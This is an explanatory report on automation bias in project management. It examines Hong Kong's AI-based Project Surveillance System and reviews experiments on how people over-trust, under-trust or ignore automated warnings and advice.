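# Automation bias in project decisions: whether AI risk warnings support or replace human judgement

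## How AI risk warnings reach a project manager

Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its record and the other available evidence justify. In project management, it arises with risk warnings, which are warnings from software that a project, task or budget is likely to go wrong. Someone has to decide whether to believe the warning and how to respond, often knowing things about the project that the software has no data on.

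A project is a piece of work with a budget, a deadline and an agreed result, such as a bridge or a new payroll system. Its manager normally keeps a project forecast, the current estimate of its final cost and finish date, and revises it as bills arrive and tasks run early or late. The manager also keeps a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong, usually with the likelihood, consequence, planned response and person responsible for each. For a school, the forecast might be HK$300 million and a September opening, and the register might include the risk that the piling crew could hit bad ground.

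Warnings can go to people at several levels of an organisation. A project manager can reorder tasks or press a supplier. A department head can move staff and money between projects, and a board can add funds, cut the scope or stop the work. More senior readers can do more about a warning, but they are likely to know less about the site.

### Two kinds of tool

Developers train predictive models on the records of finished projects. They collect past schedules or spending, along with each project's outcome, and look for patterns that preceded bad outcomes. The software then compares a live project with those patterns and produces a probability, a forecast or a colour. Because the output is specific, anyone who keeps it can later check it against what happened.

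Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft a list of risks or summarise a project's status from minutes, site records or a contract. Their output is harder to score. If eighteen of the twenty risks on a list never occur, it may still have been right to include them, and a status summary can mislead by leaving something out.

Where a tool does sort projects into likely trouble and no trouble, each case ends in one of four ways.

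| | The project goes wrong | The project would have gone well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

How often each outcome occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of projects in a group that go wrong. If 10 projects in 100 go wrong, a tool that never issues a warning is right 90 times in 100 but is useless, because it misses all 10 projects that go wrong.

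The right-hand column of the table also involves a practical difficulty. If a manager acts on a warning and the project finishes on budget, the final accounts don't show whether the action rescued the project or the warning was a false alarm.

### Hong Kong's Project Surveillance System

Hong Kong's Development Bureau, which oversees public works, has an early-warning system called the Project Surveillance System, which has an unusually detailed public description. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), the bureau commissioned a forecasting study in 2012 that drew on the costs and completion times of 25 finished projects. *Recent Consultancy Projects*, a page from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, dates the surveillance system to October 2018. From then on, the bureau applied it to "Category A" projects, which are ready for tender and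 construction and have a cost estimate approved by the legislature's Finance Committee.

That December, the bureau described the system to legislators in the Legislative Council's *Strengthening Cost Management and Uplifting Performance of Public Works Projects* as a web application built on the cashflows of more than 600 projects completed over 20 years. The bureau later added artificial intelligence with the consultancy Oxford Global Projects. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Association for Project Management (APM), a British professional body, gives the fullest account of that work and puts the historical record at 2,700 project-years and HK$450 billion of spending. If both descriptions refer to roughly the same archive, the average project contributed about four and a half years of data.

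Construction projects tend to follow a recognisable spending curve, so the tool flags projects that depart far from it for a closer look. It takes each year's cashflow as a percentage of the project's cost and compares it with past projects of the same type. The developers found that spending patterns differed between buildings above and below 150 metres, and between other works planned to last more or less than six years. PolyU's brief for a review of the system called for a separate spending curve for hospitals because of their special characteristics. A hospital project that was on track could look abnormal when compared with the curve for ordinary buildings.

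The colours are based on a project's percentile rank among comparable earlier projects. If a project is at the 5th percentile, about 95% of those projects had spent more at the same stage. Projects between the 30th and 70th percentiles are green. Those between the 5th and 30th or the 70th and 95th are amber, and those below the 5th or above the 95th are red.

These bands fix the number of alerts before anyone looks at a project. Red covers the 5% at each end (10% in total), amber the next 25% on each side (50%), and green the remaining 40%. In a portfolio of 500 projects that behaved like the historical ones, 50 would be red, 250 amber and 200 green. Most projects would carry a warning even if the whole portfolio were healthy, because the bands measure how unusual a project is.

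Cost overruns are much rarer than that. *AI in Action* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), the white paper on the system, reports that 10% of Hong Kong projects exceed their budgets. The typical project comes in 15% under budget. A later official figure is lower still. *LCQ21*, the Development Bureau's written reply to a legislator in July 2025, reports that only 15 of the 575 Category A projects approved in the previous ten years (2.6%) had needed a budget increase. That figure may rise, since some of the 575 have yet to settle their accounts.

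If all 50 overrunning projects in the portfolio of 500 had a red or amber flag, only one flag in six would precede an overrun at the higher rate, and about one in 23 at the lower rate. The other flags aren't necessarily all false alarms, because the system also checks for delay and underspending. Underspending is a cost to a government because the money set aside for one project could have been used to start another.

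The flags bypass the project manager and go to more senior officials. According to APM, heads of department reviewed amber projects and took recovery action. Red projects went to regular meetings of senior leaders, chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), the top works official. The manager's role is largely to explain the project to people who have already seen its rating.

### One flagged project

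APM gives the example of a project with an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion. After the first year of a three-and-a-half-year schedule, the project had used about 29% of its time but spent only 1% of its money. The system marked it red. The project team replied that spending would pick up in later years.

The team may have been right, since a slow first year can have innocent causes, such as a late start on one large contract. Even so, to use its full budget and finish on time, the project would have to spend the remaining 99% in two and a half years, at an average yearly rate about 40 times that of its first year. The flag cannot show whether this is possible, but it gives the senior officials a reason to ask how the team plans to do it. APM expects them to examine the basis for the promised acceleration and whether it is feasible.

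APM then gives the same project a budget of HK$4.0 billion and a machine forecast of HK$5.1 billion. That forecast is more than a quarter over the HK$4.0 billion budget but slightly under the approved HK$5.2 billion, which would leave delay as the only worry. One of the figures may be a working budget that leaves out contingency money, but APM does not explain the difference. An official would need to know which budget applies before acting on the warning, because a cost overrun and a delay call for different remedies.

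The forecast came from a later addition to the system, a neural network (a model that learns its own combinations of the inputs). It uses only three facts about a project: the percentage of progress achieved, the duration planned at the investment decision, and the share of the approved budget already spent. APM reports an error of ±8% on forecast costs for the portfolio. In a portfolio total, overestimates for some projects offset underestimates for others, so the error on any single project could be much larger.

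### What "69% accurate" could mean

APM's main accuracy claim is that the system correctly forecast a red-flag overspend 69% of the time, compared with 3% for random flags. The 69% could be the share of overruns the system caught, in which case it missed 31% of them and the number of false alarms is unknown. It could also be the share of flags that were right, known as the positive predictive value, in which case 31% of the flags were false alarms and the number of missed overruns is unknown. A department head looking at a red flag needs to know how often such flags are right, while a treasury worried about surprises cares more about how many overruns the system misses.

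The 3% for random flags should indicate which reading is correct, because random flagging gives a different result under each. Someone who flags 5% of projects at random will catch about 5% of the overruns, so the share of overruns caught by chance equals the share of projects flagged. The share of random flags that are correct equals the base rate, which is the share of all projects that overrun.

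On the first reading, 3% of projects received a flag. That does not match the published bands, which turn 5% of projects red for fast spending and another 5% for slow. On the second reading, 3% of projects overspent badly. That is close to the official 2.6%, but it also conflicts with the bands. Among 1,000 projects, 30 would overspend badly, while the top band alone would turn 50 red. Even if all 30 were among those 50, only 60% of the flags would be right, not the claimed 69%.

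So the test probably defined its flags or overspends differently from the published bands, or used projects unlike the historical ones. There would be no puzzle if the test had raised exactly as many flags as there were bad overspends, because the numbers of misses and false alarms would then be equal and 69% would be correct on both readings. APM's description of the test is too brief to show whether this happened.

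Random flags are also a very low bar, because no department chooses projects for review at random. In a comment under APM's article, Ian Heptinstall asked how the system compared with earned value management, a long-established method that sets the budgeted value of completed work against the plan and the actual spending. That comparison would be much more useful, but the article does not include it. According to the abstract of *AI in action* (2022), the report version of the white paper, the automated system was as accurate as the best human cost estimates. That accuracy is valuable to an office that has to watch hundreds of projects at once, but it is a weak reason for a manager who knows one project well to defer to the system.

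### The savings

APM credits the tools with a 10% improvement in budget allocation and a saving of nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects. The people behind these figures have a stake in them. Karlene Agard, who wrote the article, also co-wrote the white paper, and Oxford Global Projects helped build the system and published its report. Ricky Lau Chun-kit, another co-author of the white paper, appears to be the official who later became Permanent Secretary for Development (Works). These interests don't make the figures wrong. The larger weakness is that APM doesn't compare the flagged projects with similar projects that ran without flags, so readers can't tell how much the warnings themselves saved.

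Another programme in the same office makes the attribution even harder. Its staff examine cost estimates before the legislature approves the funding, and cut them by simplifying designs. The Development Bureau's reply of July 2025 credits this vetting with saving about HK$190 billion on more than 540 projects, or 16% of the sums first proposed. These savings are reductions in estimates, made before construction begins and so before a cashflow warning is possible. In some years they are close to APM's figure, which is about HK$12–13 billion at early 2023 exchange rates, so APM may have counted some of the same money. In the Development Bureau's *審核二零二五至二六年度開支預算 管制人員對立法會議員補充問題的答覆* (2025), a set of written answers on the government's spending plans, a legislator cites vetting savings of HK$13 billion for 2022–23, and the bureau reports about HK$20 billion for 2023–24 and HK$11.6 billion for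 2024–25.

### Warnings and required AI in 2026

The system's name has largely disappeared from official documents, though something like it seems to be in use. According to the July 2025 reply, construction is monitored through high-level meetings and the Integrated Capital Works Platform, a shared database that the bureau launched in 2022. *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations* (Thian, 2025) reports that the platform covers more than 200 projects worth HK$600 billion. Frankie Fung, a bureau official, told Thian that AI analysis of payment patterns and progress can detect early signs of overruns or delay. The Surveillance System uses the same method, though the software may be different. The Development Bureau's spending plan for 2026–27, *Head 159* (2026), promises continued monitoring and a new Project Cost Management Platform, but it doesn't mention the older system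 either.

Meanwhile the Development Bureau has made other kinds of AI compulsory. Its circular of 4 March, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026), covers consultancies above HK$15 million and works contracts above HK$30 million that go out to tender from 1 June 2026. Senior officers can grant exemptions, for instance to projects with little technical content. The companion document, *Inventory of Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology in Capital Works Projects* (2026), requires AI for designing foundations and retaining structures, checking tender documents, and retrieving site records to answer questions and write progress reports, but not for risk prediction.

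The reporting tool uses a language model with retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the site database for relevant records and writes its text from them. The inventory requires links to the source records so that users can verify the result, and contractors must tell the client which reports the assistant helped to write. The inventory sets no minimum accuracy for the summaries. A progress report that left out a late delivery would meet the requirements as long as its links worked, and a manager would have to check the site records to notice the omission.

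## What automation bias is and how it differs from sensible trust

A manager who relies too heavily on a machine can make two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, the software predicts a delay, and the manager pays for weekend shifts even though the site diary shows the work is on schedule. An error of omission means overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the dashboard is green, so the manager doesn't ask why a school due to open in September still has no roof in August.

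### From the cockpit to the office

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. Airlines were bringing in computers that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, largely to reduce human error. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers would also create new kinds of error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an aid that monitored the systems and recommended decisions, and the other half used only the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid performed much better, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

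Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although in interviews they insisted that they would only have reduced its power. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. A project manager who acted on a bad warning might likewise sincerely recall that the site had looked troubled. In the same experiment, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

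In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and explained much of it through attention. When a machine seems reliable and other work is pressing, people look at the underlying information less often and take in less of what they see. On this account, a manager with nine other projects can miss a site report that contradicts the software without ever deciding that the software was the better source.

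Philosophers still debate what exactly goes wrong in automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss one account that treats it as a mental shortcut and another as excessive trust.

### Complacency, anchoring and biased algorithms

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, usually because it has worked well so far. It overlaps with automation bias but can exist even when the machine's output is correct. A manager who opens the dashboard once a quarter is complacent even while everything is going well. If the manager then misses a problem, the complacency has led to an error of omission.

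Anchoring is the influence of the first number a person sees on their own estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. If a manager sees a forecast of HK$360 million before making an estimate, the estimate may drift towards that figure whether it came from software, a colleague or a typing error. Automation bias, by contrast, depends on the number coming from a machine. Researchers often struggle to separate the two in experiments, because the machine's forecast is both advice and an anchor.

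A biased algorithm makes systematic errors, whoever reads its output. It might, for example, assess hospitals against a spending curve for ordinary buildings. An official who knew of this fault and discounted the algorithm's warnings would not be showing automation bias. Another official could show automation bias even with a model whose errors were small and random, by giving its output far too much weight.

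### Four managers

A manager shows automation bias by giving a machine's output more weight than the information available at the time could justify. Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not enough to show bias, since any useful adviser is sometimes wrong. Suppose a system warns that a HK$300 million school will miss its September opening, and 80 of every 100 such warnings have been correct.

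One manager checks the site diary and the suppliers' delivery dates, finds nothing to contradict the warning, and books an extra crew. The school would have been ready anyway. The manager has wasted some money but has made no error of judgement, because acting on such warnings is right four times in five. Less reliable warnings deserve less trust. If only one Hong Kong flag in six precedes an overrun, an official who treats a flag as near proof of one is giving it too much weight, even if the project does overrun. A weak warning can still justify asking the project team a question, because that takes little effort.

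Another manager hears from the site engineer that the missing windows arrived yesterday and aren't in the database yet, but dismisses the report because the system "has more data". Suppose that, out of 100 projects with a warning like this, engineers send reassuring reports on 18 of the 20 where the warning is false and 16 of the 80 where it is correct. The warning is then correct in 16 of the 34 projects with a reassuring report, so the report should have cut the manager's estimate of the risk from 80% to about 47%. Ignoring it is automation bias, and if the school is on schedule, acting on the warning is an error of commission. If the school does open late, the manager was lucky, but the reasoning was just as poor. The manager would have had a reason to discount the report if this engineer had often been wrong about deliveries.

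A third manager sees a green dashboard every week and stops visiting the site. The dashboard has hardly ever been wrong, but where overruns are rare, a tool that never gave a warning would also hardly ever be wrong. Visiting every two weeks instead of every week might be reasonable. Stopping the visits removes the manager's main independent source of information. If the roofing contractor then leaves the site and the dashboard stays green, the manager misses the problem, which is an error of omission.

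The last manager privately doubts the warning but books the extra crew anyway, because nobody gets blamed for heeding a warning. This is a defensive decision, not automation bias, because the warning hasn't changed the manager's view of the project. To an observer, however, the manager appears convinced. Worries about appearances can also have the opposite effect. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which such worries made participants 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow an AI they knew to be 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. To tell bias from self-protection, a researcher would have to ask managers what they believe as well as record what they do.

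### Counting changes of mind

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to ask people for a judgement, show them the machine's advice and ask again. Researchers then count the cases in which people changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Medical researchers call these negative consultations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier medical studies put the rate at 6% to 11%.

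The count's main strength is that it leaves out mistakes people had already made on their own. It also leaves out most errors of omission, because someone who gets no warning has no advice to follow. It can also make sensible people look biased. If the manager who booked the extra crew had first expected the school to open on time, changing their mind would be recorded as a negative consultation, although following the warning was reasonable. The count measures the harm done by wrong advice. To establish bias, a researcher also has to show that the advice deserved less weight than it got.

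For forecasts, researchers can measure that weight directly:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a manager expects a project to cost HK$300 million, sees a machine forecast of HK$360 million and settles on HK$330 million, the weight given to the advice is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a benchmark of about 50% for well-meant, independent advice. The right weight depends on how accurate the manager and the forecaster each are, so a manager who moved 70% of the way towards a much better forecaster would not be showing bias.

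### Pathologists judging the same images twice

Rosbach and colleagues used both measures in a study of 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which helps laboratories decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Each person judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with help from an AI. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

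The AI was a working model that identified cells very accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the rest. Participants saw its estimate, the cells it had detected and some examples meant to explain its reasoning.

On average, the AI made participants' estimates more accurate. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count changes of mind, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 assisted judgements, participants crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 right ones wrong (7% of all 560).

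So the changes that affected sequencing did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates improved overall. This is possible because most estimates changed without crossing the threshold. The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

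Some of the 38 changes and some of the 29 improvements may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often give different estimates when they see the same image again, and the study had no second round without AI to show how often that happens.

Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgements in each condition. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but groups of 19 are too small for much confidence in that gap, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. They did find a statistically significant rise in the weight participants gave the AI under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54, using a version of the measure limited to between 0 and 1.

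Participants who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, gave the AI less weight. Those who felt more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, but either could cause the other, because seeing that the AI's answer matches your own can raise your confidence.

### The effort of correcting a machine

Over-reliance means following the machine when the person's own judgement would have been better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Interfaces differ, for example, in how much work it takes to disagree with the machine.

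In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Everyone saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards their score. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

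The extra typing made people correct fewer figures and miss more errors, but it also stopped some of them from changing figures that were already right. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics. If project software lets managers accept a warning with one click but requires a written reason to dismiss it, they could likewise become more willing to accept warnings without becoming less accurate overall.

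Attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, though the sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so another difference between the groups could explain the result. The test also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting them all 43%. If the tool had been right nine times in ten, the same scepticism could easily have lowered a person's score.

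Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules. A project manager would probably spot an extra zero in a budget more easily than a forecast that compared a hospital with office blocks.

### When a better AI gets less scrutiny

A more accurate machine gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a simple model of hiring. Checking a candidate takes effort, C, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter uses the machine's output to judge the probability that the candidate is good, and checks only if that probability lies between C and 1 − C.

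If the cost of checking, C, is 0.1 and the machine's probability is 95%, trusting the machine carries an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than C. At 80% the expected loss is 0.2, so checking is worthwhile. A more precise machine produces more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer cases. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, so with fewer checks, recruiters can make more mistakes with a better machine.

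The recruiter in this model isn't biased, because each decision to skip a check is sensible given the effort checking takes, though an employer who bears the consequences of mistakes might prefer more checking. The assumption that checking always works also fits projects badly, since a manager can't know for certain what a bridge will cost in three years, however much effort they put into checking.

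Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had measured that ability, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI were told in the instructions how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table combines the averages for recruiters without AI and Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.

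| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | AI advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They were also one point more accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, their lead was borderline statistically significant.

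Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% accurate AI would have done much better alone than the recruiters did with it. On average, then, they gave it too little weight. The experiment is evidence that people check a better AI less, but poor evidence that they trust it too much. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording rather than the accuracy figure may have changed how recruiters behaved. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

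### Executives and a confident chatbot

The experiment closest to a manager's own work involved more than 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the study, which appeared in *Harvard Business Review*. Participants saw a recent chart of chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then discussed it in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

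On average, forecasts rose by $5.11 after people used ChatGPT and fell by $2.20 after discussion. A month later, the second forecasts proved less accurate than the first in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the discussion group. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed the executives. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody received the same advice in a plainer or more hesitant form. The accuracy result also depends on Nvidia's share price on a single date, and the more optimistic forecasts could have looked better if the shares had risen sharply that month. The decimals in the forecasts might have come straight from ChatGPT's answers. The evidence is firmer that the two kinds of advice moved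 experienced people's forecasts in opposite directions. A project manager who asks a chatbot about a budget could be influenced in the same way.

### Conflicting findings

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, though researchers often expect it to. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased reliance and another in which they reduced it. This may be because a deadline leaves less time to check a machine's advice but also less time to read and absorb it. Their own experiment used a ten-second countdown, whereas the pressure in a laboratory usually comes from a backlog of cases. A project manager with forty flags to review before a board meeting faces the same kind of backlog.

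Much of the early research linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, but it also appears when they have only one. The difficulty of checking the machine's output may matter as much as the number of tasks. A forecast that a project will overrun is hard to check because the final accounts may be years away.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Earlier work they cite had found that people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. However, the workers in the experiment saw only ten tables, while a manager may use the same software for years.

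Experience seems to reduce reliance, but that isn't always an advantage. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, so they gained more than their less experienced colleagues from the AI that was 75% accurate, and less from the almost perfect one.

The choice of participants may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three studies that gave experts realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. On that basis, project managers should be less prone to it than the online workers. But a risk warning is a prediction, and most of the studies that found automation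 bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder to judge.

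## How false alarms and missed risks change the response to warnings

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when a warning appears, and reliance on silence means acting as if all is well when no warning appears. A department head complies by ordering a review of a red project, and relies on silence by skipping a review because a project is green. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance on silence leads to errors of omission.

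Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed the distinction after an experiment in which students doing a simulated production task had to spot problems by eye with help from a warning indicator. Some indicators were much more informative than others. The students partly adjusted to their indicator's quality, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the measurements the students were judging. A bad warning printed on a project's cost chart might be harder to dismiss than the same warning in a separate email.

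### What a warning and a silence are worth

The positive predictive value has a counterpart for silences, the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct:

positive predictive value = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

Suppose a department runs 200 projects, of which 20 will overrun. It can choose between a sensitive system, which warns on fairly weak evidence, and a strict one, which needs stronger evidence.

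| | Sensitive system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Overruns caught | 16 | 10 |
| Overruns missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 27 | 9 |
| Correct silences | 153 | 171 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% (16 of 43) | 53% (10 of 19) |
| Negative predictive value | 97% (153 of 157) | 94% (171 of 181) |

A department head deciding whether to act on a warning should go by the positive predictive value, which is the share of projects with warnings that go wrong. Overruns that the system missed don't count towards this share, because they are all among the other projects. When there is no warning, the department head should go by the negative predictive value, which is the share of projects without warnings that stay on track. False alarms don't make a project without a warning any more likely to overrun.

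Both negative predictive values are high partly because 90% of the projects will stay within budget anyway. A better measure is how much the absence of a warning lowers the risk of an overrun. That risk falls from 10% to about 5.5% when the strict system gives no warning, and to about 2.5% when the sensitive system gives none.

Predictive values also depend on the base rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, note that even a technically good alarm system can have a low positive predictive value if problems are rare. The sensitive system catches 80% of overruns and gives false alarms on 15% of healthy projects. If only 5 of the 200 projects were going to overrun, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 29 false alarms, so only 12% of its warnings would be correct. A department with few overruns therefore can't assume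 that a tool's warnings will be as trustworthy as they were in a portfolio with more overruns.

### When a review pays

Suppose reviewing a project costs 1 unit and acting on a true warning saves 5. If the chance of trouble is p, the expected gain from a review is 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 20%.

The sensitive system's warnings are correct 37% of the time, well above that threshold. Reviewing all 43 projects it flags costs 43 units and saves 80, a net gain of 37. Reviewing the 19 projects the strict system flags costs 19 and saves 50, a net gain of 31. The sensitive system is therefore worth more, although most of its warnings are false. A department that ignored its warnings because most are false would be applying a 50% threshold instead of the correct 20%, and would give up the entire net gain of 37 units.

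Projects without a warning fall far below the threshold under either system, so full reviews of them would cost more than they saved. Cheaper checks, such as reading the monthly site report, could still be worthwhile.

The answer changes if the department has too few people to follow up every warning. With time for only 19 reviews, it would find about 7 overruns by picking at random from the sensitive system's 43 warnings, but 10 by using the strict system. The answer also depends on how common overruns are. In the portfolio with only 5 overruns, reviewing the sensitive system's 33 warnings would cost 33 units and save 20, so it would be sensible to ignore them.

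### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms may respond slowly to later warnings or ignore them. Alarm researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Manzey and colleagues measured how false alarms change people's responses to warnings, using 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When it flagged a container, they had five seconds to decide whether to send it for reworking, and they could not check whether the alarm was right. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. By changing how many containers were faulty, the researchers produced positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are correct) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. After a practice round, they told the students how reliable the alarms were.

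When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, 16 of 21 students responded to almost all of them. When half or fewer were correct, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and the remaining three responded to almost all.

Ignoring the alarms was often the right choice. A wrong decision lost as many points as a correct one earned, so responding raised the expected score only if more than 50% of alarms were correct. When only 10% or 30% were correct, students could expect the best score by ignoring every alarm. Those who responded to some were probability matching, which means acting on roughly the share of alarms they believed to be correct. If the department with the sensitive system did this, it would review about 16 of its 43 warnings, chosen at random, and gain about 14 units instead of 37.

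Lower compliance is therefore harmful only if the warnings are still worth following. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded promptly when 39% or more of warnings were correct but slowly when only 25% were. Under the costs assumed here, a project review would still be worthwhile at 25%.

### Checking before deciding

Unlike the students in that experiment, a project manager can usually investigate a warning. Manzey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new students who could inspect a container before deciding. An inspection took about eight seconds, always gave the right answer, and stopped the student from working on the supply orders.

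The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most students checked nearly all of them, and none routinely ignored them. Students were more often wrong about how to respond when the alarms were more reliable, because they often followed those alarms without checking. They made the right decision on 87% of alarms when 90% of the alarms were correct, compared with 98% when only 10% were correct.

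The checks reduced the students' other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were correct, students completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. They were also much more willing to accept a small risk of a false alarm than an equal risk of a miss, although both lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that following a wrong alarm may feel more forgivable than ignoring a correct one. The chemical plant scenario may also have made misses seem more dangerous.

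In a third experiment, with 60 students, making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task had a clearer effect in a fourth experiment, also with 60 students. With the extra task, students ignored most alarms when only 10% were correct, and followed most without checking when 70% were correct.

The extra work also made students less likely to check the system when it gave no warning. In the second experiment, students without the extra task checked almost no green lights when 98% of them were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct. The drop from 98% to 93% is close to the difference between the sensitive and strict systems, so a busy department that switched to the strict system might not notice that its green ratings had become less reliable.

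### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

If people followed Meyer's logic exactly, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for faults. Some students had no aid, and others had a perfect aid, one that often gave false alarms, or one that often missed faults.

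Both unreliable aids were right on 60% of 80 trials, half of which contained a fault. One detected all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms, while the other missed 32 faults but raised no false alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.9 seconds to report a fault, compared with 0.9 seconds for those with the miss-prone aid and 0.8 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse at telling faults from normal readings.

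Misses did not make students slower to respond when an alarm did sound. False alarms seemed to reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence. Even when no alarm had sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge, although their aid never missed a fault. The aid sounded an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, so they may have been looking at the gauge to prepare for the next one, which is among the possible explanations Dixon and colleagues list. The sensitive project system warns much less often, on 43 of 200 projects.

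*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same imbalance with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. The researchers kept cues of one colour correct 90% of the time and made the other colour correct either 75% or 95% of the time. Making the green cues less accurate had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students did not rely on the green cues at all, although 90% of those were correct.

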